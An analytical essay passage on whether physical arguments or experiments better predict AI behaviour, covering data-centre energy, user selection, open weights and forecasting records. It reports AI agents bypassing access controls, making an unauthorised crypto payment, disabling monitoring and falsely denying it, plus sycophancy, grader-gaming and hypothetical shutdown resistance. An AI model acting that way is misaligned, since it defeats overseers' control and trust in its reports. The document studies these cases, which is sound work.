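How companies treat waste is slightly better evidence. For every unit of energy that reaches its computers, an older data centre might use another 0.6 units for cooling and power distribution, while the best large ones use 0.1 to 0.2. Companies have paid to reduce this overhead, which makes sense if they want cheap computing but not if they are driven to produce heat. A defender of the principle could answer that companies use the saved power to run more computers. With a 160-megawatt grid connection, cutting the overhead from 0.6 to 0.2 lets a data centre run 133 megawatts of computers instead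 of 100, and the total heat stays the same.

The choice of fuel is harder to explain with the principle. Running a data centre on gas adds new heat to the planet, while running it on wind or sunlight adds little. Kitson reports forecasts that in 2030 gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, while renewable sources will supply around 70% in the European Union. The same computing will therefore add much less heat in Europe. Differences in policy and fuel supply are enough to explain this.

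A fall in demand would separate the two explanations more clearly. Suppose investors lost confidence in AI while working chips and electricity were still available. If ordinary demand determines electricity use, companies would leave chips idle and consumption would drop. If systems evolve to dissipate as much as their constraints allow, the chips should keep running. The IEA expects the growth of data centres to be sensitive to market sentiment, which fits the demand explanation. Counting the investors' pessimism as another constraint would be the circularity that Han and colleagues warned about.

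### What customers and users reward

The thesis of *Darwin's LLMs*, which argues from Lewontin's three conditions, is roughly that natural selection is already shaping AI, whatever companies and legislators intend. But people still do the selecting. Developers choose which version to release, customers choose which one to pay for, and users' ratings can feed back into training.

Customers reward both low prices and more capable models. The cost of generating text has fallen by orders of magnitude in several years. The IEA finds that competition and users' expectations lead companies to deploy more capable models than many tasks need. Major providers reported that their revenue rose fivefold in a year while their active users tripled, so revenue per user rose by about two-thirds even as each task became cheaper to run.

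Companies also have reasons to compete on how well their models behave. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that pressure to release new models has led companies to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. The domestication view predicts this. But a model that had learned to please its graders might also score well, so better scores are only moderate evidence of better behaviour outside the tests.

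Users' approval can also favour traits that developers don't want. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people too much. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Users had seemed to like the new version in trials before its release.

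In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Users' attachment kept a model in service after its developer, OpenAI, had tried to retire it. The model didn't need a survival instinct for this to happen, just as a popular tomato variety doesn't need one to stay in cultivation. But OpenAI could still overrule its users because it controlled the weights.

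### Models that nobody can withdraw

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the model. For example, the American company Meta published the weights of a Llama model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained that model further on answers from its own model, R1, and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models, then included it in a comparison of energy use, and the IEA used measurements of it for some of its energy estimates. Meta could not have taken the Llama model back if it had disliked what DeepSeek did.

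Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. There must be far fewer working copies, since one user may download the same file many times, but still too many for any company to track down.

To run a copy of a model, somebody has to supply chips and electricity as well as the file. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which together draw up to 1,400 watts. Users can compress the model to fit cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality.

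Control over computing power is much more concentrated than control over model files. According to the IEA, five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. This puts public models somewhere between the domestication and ecosystem scenarios. Anyone with modest resources can make a new version of a model, but it spreads only as far as people are willing to run it. Public models would be much closer to the ecosystem scenario if copies began to earn or steal enough computing power to keep themselves running.

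### Misbehaving agents at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI published its first six reports of models acting against its intentions, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would disclose such cases. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October. Some cases happened during training or testing but affected real websites, money and computer systems. Agents got around access controls, for example, and one made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. In at least two cases, the agent questioned in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical before going ahead.

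ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later reports of agents disabling monitoring. One agent turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search. Another removed a monitor so that a program would match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. OpenAI says the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, but that it doesn't yet have a "satisfying explanation".

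Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will take resources and weaken oversight, and these cases include both. But the cryptocurrency payment was meant to complete a task, and the published account doesn't describe the agent stockpiling money. Over-persistence can explain the disabled monitoring too, since both agents were following instructions they had read too broadly. It explains the false denial less well, because the denial did nothing to improve the program. The agent may have been trying to make its work look better, or may have been wrong about what it had done.

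The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suspects that training rewarded some of this behaviour. He wrote of OpenAI's automated graders, "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway". Suppose an agent can solve 30% of its tasks honestly, while cheating always produces an answer that looks right. If the grader catches half the cheating, cheating is rewarded 50% of the time, so training will favour it. The grader would have to catch more than 70% to reverse this. In one case Forlini describes, an agent bypassed access controls, and a grader marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect.

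If Bengio is right, OpenAI made the same mistake as the greenhouse growers who copied whichever agents reported the best harvests.

### Why the reports don't give a rate

To calculate how often agents misbehave, we would need the number of incidents and the number of opportunities agents had to cause one, and outsiders know neither. OpenAI didn't learn of three of the June incidents until August or September. It also didn't disclose at least one episode it knew about. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German software wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed its agents' activity there.

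OpenAI published 19 incidents, which would be the total if it had found and published every one. If it had found one in ten and published half of those, the total would be 380. Over a million agent runs, the rate would be about one incident in 53,000 runs in the first case and one in 2,600 in the second. We don't know which rate is closer to the truth, or whether a million is close to the right number of runs.

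The count also depends on the reporting rules. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven ways these systems differ, including who submits reports, which incidents they cover and whether anyone enforces the rules. OpenAI reports on itself voluntarily. If a rival published only three cases, its agents might be safer, or it might have searched less thoroughly. OpenAI's own counts will also be hard to compare over time. It has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so it could report more incidents next year even if its agents behave better.

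The reports show that agents sometimes break rules in real computer systems without researchers setting up a scenario to provoke them, and that the company can take months to notice. One confirmed case is enough to establish that this happens, but nineteen are not enough to establish whether it is typical, and they certainly don't show that physics makes it inevitable.

### From real use back to the laboratory

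Observing AI in use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method OpenAI developed for finding them. A reasoning model examines how users responded to an AI system and looks for signs that the system did something wrong. The method should work best when users notice the problem, so it may be worse at detecting flattery, because people who enjoy being flattered have little reason to complain.

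Finding the cause of misbehaviour is harder, because so much changes at once in ordinary use. A newer agent has usually had more training than its predecessor, and may also have longer tasks, wider access and closer monitoring. If it breaks more rules, any of these could be responsible. It may also use more electricity, but that wouldn't show that its need for energy caused the misbehaviour.

Researchers can repeat a case from real use, changing one thing at a time. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. One such test could give an agent a programming task that it can finish equally well with the monitor on or off, with no instruction that it could mistake for permission to remove the monitor. The over-persistence explanation would gain support if the agent left the monitor alone, but would not be enough if the agent still removed it.

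## How much weight physical reasoning deserves against experiments

Suppose an AI agent behaves well in a test, but someone has an argument from physics that agents like it will eventually resist being switched off. To weigh the two against each other, we need to know how far to trust the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

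X is the event in question, and A means that the argument is sound. The argument can supply only P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound, so the other numbers have to come from elsewhere.

Suppose a physical argument, if sound, would make it 99% likely that capable agents will resist being switched off even after finishing their work. We think the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and without it we would put the likelihood of such resistance at 20%. The overall probability is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 28%.

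Raising the chance that the argument is sound from 10% to 20% would add nearly 8 percentage points to our estimate, while making its conclusion follow with complete certainty would add only 0.1. Debates about whether a conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, like Ellen and Porter's about the displacement of humanity, are therefore often about the less important number. Even if we became sure that the argument was unsound, our estimate would return to 20%, not zero.

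The formula also applies to claims of impossibility. Suppose someone argues from physical limits that superintelligence can't exist. If we think the argument has a 10% chance of being sound, and would otherwise give superintelligence a 60% chance, we should lower that to 54%.

### Estimating whether an argument is sound

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with tiny risks. A report may put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and still have a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when the report is mistaken, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, although nobody can be that sure of having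 made no mistakes.

To estimate P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, Ord and colleagues split the argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. All three have to be good enough for the purpose. Suppose an argument about AI uses thermodynamics, which we are 99.9% sure of, and its arithmetic is 95% likely to be right. If the model connecting thermodynamics to AI has a 30% chance of being adequate, the argument has a 28% chance of being sound. Greater confidence in thermodynamics would hardly change that figure.

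Experts also make mistakes at this middle stage. Sandberg later co-wrote the paper on sleeping alien civilisations, which applied Landauer's principle correctly but used the wrong temperature.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. They treat this as a minimum for the share of papers that are flawed, since many flawed papers don't need retracting. Physical arguments about AI probably fail far more often, because some of them contradict each other. If the conclusion of one argument is that AI will make the Earth uninhabitable, and the conclusion of another is that AI will leave the Earth alone, at most one is true, so their average chance of being right can't exceed 50%.

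### Chains of steps

An argument with several uncertain steps is weaker than any one of them. If five steps each have an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Even small chances of error add up over many steps. Ord and colleagues examined a particle collider safety analysis that took about 30 steps to reach a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

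The same multiplication can also make an estimate too low. People often judge each step separately and forget that the steps are correlated. Suppose each of five steps looks 80% likely on its own. Multiplying those figures gives the chain a 33% chance, but if the first step being true makes each of the other four 95% likely, the chance is 65%. Someone who wants a small number can also keep splitting the story into more steps and assign each a modest-looking doubt. Yudkowsky has called this the multiple-stage fallacy.

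A conclusion may also be true for a reason other than the one given. An AI might resist shutdown because it wants resources, because it learned to finish tasks whatever the consequences, or because it is imitating fiction. If two independent chains of reasoning lead to the same conclusion and each has a 33% chance of being right, there is a 55% chance that at least one is. Physicists combined several arguments in this way when they assessed a different collider, the Large Hadron Collider. Ord and colleagues describe three arguments that any black holes it made would be harmless, each covering the case where the previous one fails: they should evaporate, any that didn't should be unable to shed their electric charge, and any that could should already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

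Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, uses a chain of conditional steps to estimate the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates also warns that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are very uncertain. Suppose a chain has five steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others. The average chance for the whole chain is about 3%, but in half of the 32 possible combinations it is below 0.1%, and in one it is 59%.

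Bates prefers to show the whole spread, which is more informative than a single figure. But the average still matters for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because most of the risk comes from the rare combination in which every step is likely.

### What one experiment can change

We can update our estimate of X after an experiment by using the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if X is true divided by its probability if X is false:

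odds after = odds before × P(result | X) / P(result | not X).

Suppose researchers tell an agent that they will switch it off after it has solved every problem. We estimate an 80% chance that it will resist if X is true. If X is false, we estimate a 20% chance that it will resist anyway, perhaps because the situation resembles a familiar story. We start with a 28% probability that X is true, or odds of 0.39 to 1. If the agent resists, we multiply the odds by 4 and the probability rises to 61%, and if it doesn't, we divide them by 4 and the probability falls to 9%.

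With these numbers, the result also changes the chance that the physical argument is sound, from 10% to about 22% if the agent resists and to about 3% if it doesn't.

A result can support a theory only if a different result would have counted against it, so a theory that fits every result can't gain support from any of them. The free energy principle, for example, makes neither resistance nor cooperation more likely than we already thought, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and our estimate doesn't change.

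Experiments can also have a likelihood ratio near 1. If agents recognise the test and behave as they think the grader wants, as later versions of o3 tended to, an agent that values its survival may cooperate just as often as one that doesn't. Its cooperation is then almost no evidence about whether it values its survival. Experiments are more informative when the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

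### Four past calculations

We could also look at how well theoretical predictions have done before. In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated the age of the Earth from the heat flowing out of it. If a molten planet cools by conduction, the temperature gradient near its surface gets shallower with time, and its age is

t = T² / (πκG²).

Here T is the starting temperature, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock, and G is the rise in temperature per metre of depth. With T = 3,900 °C, κ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second and G = 0.036 °C per metre, the calculated age is about 100 million years. Kelvin later reduced his estimate to between 20 and 40 million years, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

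Kelvin used the correct law of heat conduction but wrongly assumed that the Earth had no internal source of heat and that its interior didn't move. Ord and colleagues call this a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. But in 1895 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry pointed out that the Earth could be billions of years old if its deep interior carried heat more easily than surface rock does. Geophysicists now think that the slow movement of hot rock inside the Earth accounts for more of Kelvin's error than radioactivity does. Geologists studying layers of sediment already had reasons to think he was wrong.

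In 1946, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. Where they didn't know how readily nitrogen would fuse, they chose values that favoured ignition, and the gas still lost more energy than fusion released. Countries have since exploded far larger bombs without igniting the atmosphere.

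Eight years later, weapons designers at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, expected the Castle Bravo test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT. It released 15 million, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory but had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

The fourth case is from learning theory, which led many researchers to expect that very large neural networks would overfit. In simplified form, a typical theorem guarantees that a network's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on the training examples by at most about √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n the number of examples. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 images. For this network, the formula gives a limit of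 about 570%, which rules nothing out because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The network could memorise randomly chosen labels for every image, but when trained on the correct labels, it classified over 85% of new images correctly.

The theorem was true, but researchers had treated its upper limit on error as a prediction of the actual error. Belrose and Pope cite the same failed prediction against counting arguments about scheming.

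The atmospheric ignition question was easier than the others because Konopinski and his colleagues only had to show which of two quantities was larger. They could therefore assume the worst plausible value for anything they didn't know. Kelvin and the designers of Castle Bravo needed an actual number, so they had to include every important process. Landauer's principle supports an argument like Konopinski's when it limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given supply of free energy. Forecasting what an AI will want is closer to Kelvin's problem, because one missing fact about the AI's training could change the answer.

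We can't infer from these four cases how often physical reasoning succeeds, because people remember surprising failures more than successes. Suppose scientists made 1,000 calculations and 950 were right. If historians described one in five failures but only one in 100 successes, their books would contain 10 failures and about 10 successes. A reader would conclude that such calculations fail half the time, when the true rate is 5%.

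### Do present models tell us about stronger ones?

Experiments have a similar problem if future AI works differently from the models researchers can test now. Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argues that it will. The classic warnings about AI concern systems that model the world, form plans and deceive people in pursuit of their goals, as humans can. In Ruthenis's view, language models don't do this, which makes them safe but also prevents them from being generally intelligent. When developers remove that limit, they will also remove the safety. If so, reassuring results from language models would be as little use for predicting advanced AI as studying gorilla brains is for learning to win moral debates with people.

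We can put this disagreement into the likelihood ratio. Suppose there is a 50% chance that future agents will resemble today's in the relevant way. If they won't, resistance in today's test is equally likely whether X is true or false, say 50% either way. The ratio is then

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.9,

so an agent's resistance would raise our estimate from 28% to 42% instead of 61%. If the chance of resemblance were only 10%, the estimate would rise to about 30%. Doubts about resemblance weaken alarming results as much as reassuring ones.

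Ruthenis's post also predicted that language models and similar AIs would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries", because the same limit that kept them safe would prevent it. But by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

Ruthenis could answer that developers have changed how they train and use these models, so they are no longer the systems described in the post. That would fit Ruthenis's warning that a small change might remove the limit without anyone noticing. But experiments on these newer models would then test something much closer to the AI that worries Ruthenis. Either way, the claim that there is "nearly no data" has become harder to defend. Solving mathematical problems doesn't show that a model has secret long-term plans, but researchers can now look for such plans in systems capable of major discoveries.

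A reviewer of the post also called its thesis overstated, because existing AI has probably captured some of the brain's important algorithms. But the reviewer agreed that success in aligning today's models doesn't show that alignment is easy. Theories that predict catastrophe from very capable AI also predict roughly the behaviour we see in weaker AI. When two theories predict the same result, observing it gives a likelihood ratio near 1, so even a careful experiment does little to favour one over the other.

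Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, recommends using several kinds of evidence together. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he draws on the physicist Philip Anderson's idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Forecasts based on current trends can miss such changes, so in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) proposes also reasoning about imagined systems. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he suggests a weight of 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems in general and 2 for thought experiments, with much smaller weights for evolution, the economy and other comparisons.

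Steinhardt thinks it is defensible to weight current models over thought experiments by 2 to 1, or the reverse, but not by 5 to 1. The choice of weights can change a forecast considerably. If experiments suggest a 10% chance of some behaviour and a thought experiment suggests 90%, weighting the experiments 2 to 1 gives 37%. Weighting them 5 to 1 gives 23%, and weighting the thought experiment 5 to 1 gives 77%.

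A commenter objected that weights only make sense for a specific question, and Steinhardt agrees that they should vary. Physics deserves nearly all the weight in determining the minimum heat from erasing a bit, but almost none in predicting whether a model flatters its users.

Some experimental findings hold even in very different systems. In the 1940s, molecular biologists studied viruses that infect bacteria, and much of what they learned about genes also held for people. In 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to an image could make neural networks misclassify it, and networks with very different designs have since shown the same weakness. But these findings carried over because the underlying mechanism stayed the same. Before extending a result to stronger AI, we should ask what produced it and whether that is likely to change.

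### The missing theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain why deduction works better for some risks than others. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can estimate how the frequency of impacts falls with their size. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Together, these estimates give the probability of a disaster that nobody has seen. AI risk depends on technology and government as well as physics, and no accepted theory connects the three. There are also no past cases similar enough to supply a rate.

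Without either, forecasters have to use their own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a large tournament on risks to humanity. Two of them were physical arguments with opposite implications. One was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. The other was that people needn't worry as much because AI might look for resources in space.

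A good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks without anyone detecting it from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers.

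This objection is strong against precise figures but weaker against using probabilities at all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to consult when they warned against its launch in 1986. Officials still had to decide whether to launch. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) also defends assigning probabilities to rare or unique events as a useful input to policy.

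In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that experts don't have to express their uncertainty as a single probability, and recommends other tools for when there is little evidence. A range is one simple option. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of being sound and would make X 99% likely if it were, but we have no idea how likely X is otherwise. Then P(X) could be anywhere from 10% to almost 100%. If the argument had a 90% chance of being sound, the range would be 89% to 99%. A single figure such as 28% hides how little the weaker argument narrows the range.

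### Why sceptics and worriers disagree

In 2023, researchers brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks to find out why well-informed people disagree about AI risk. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

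The two groups differed in how they treated theory. The worried group gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help people forecast the future. The sceptics also started from the expectation that the world would change slowly, as it usually has, whereas the worried group pointed out that humans, arriving as a more intelligent species, had driven many large animals to extinction. Lack of effort doesn't explain the gap, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median member of the worried group spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

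The researchers then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change both groups' minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, or a similar group would find models with dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Even the answer to this question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

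In the study's example of a question about as informative as this one, a sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.4% if the answer is yes and to 0.4% if it is no. The "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Moving from the sceptics' 0.12% to the worriers' 20% would take a combined ratio of about 210, which is four or five independent "yes" results of this strength.

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in human well-being, the medians were 30% for sceptics and 40% for worriers. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. Thermodynamic arguments rarely help with that, because the direction a process tends to take doesn't determine its speed.

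The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their beliefs about AI risk, though not by much. This partly counters Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

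The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem comparable to the seven Millennium problems, a famous set in mathematics, was about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters had given this only a 5% chance as late as that summer. Alexander calls AI an anomaly, a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

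Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for 2025 were mostly close. On FrontierMath, forecasters predicted 40% and models reached 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, on which forecasters predicted 62% and models reached 82%. Todd and most forecasters also correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

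AI progress was at first slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to 75%. But by November, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up AI research more than expected. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

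These errors are a reason not to trust trends too much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, based a January forecast partly on how fast the length of software tasks that AI could complete had been growing. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too conservative by March. But physical reasoning did no better. Dettmers expected hardware limits to stall progress soon, which was an error in the same direction as the superforecasters'.

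The scores also concern predictions of what AI can do, and someone who predicts that well may be no better than others at predicting what AI will pursue. The scores favour people who expected fast progress, but an AI that improves fast could still be obedient. The Forecasting Research Institute left open a similar question about how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should make us trust the same people's forecasts for 2100.

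Dated forecasts at least let people discover their mistakes. Cotra noticed a problem within two months, and Todd corrected two mistakes in method by the end of 2025. Few of the physical arguments about AI include dates. Han and colleagues did give dates for humanity's climb up the Kardashev scale, but the earliest is about the year 2600.
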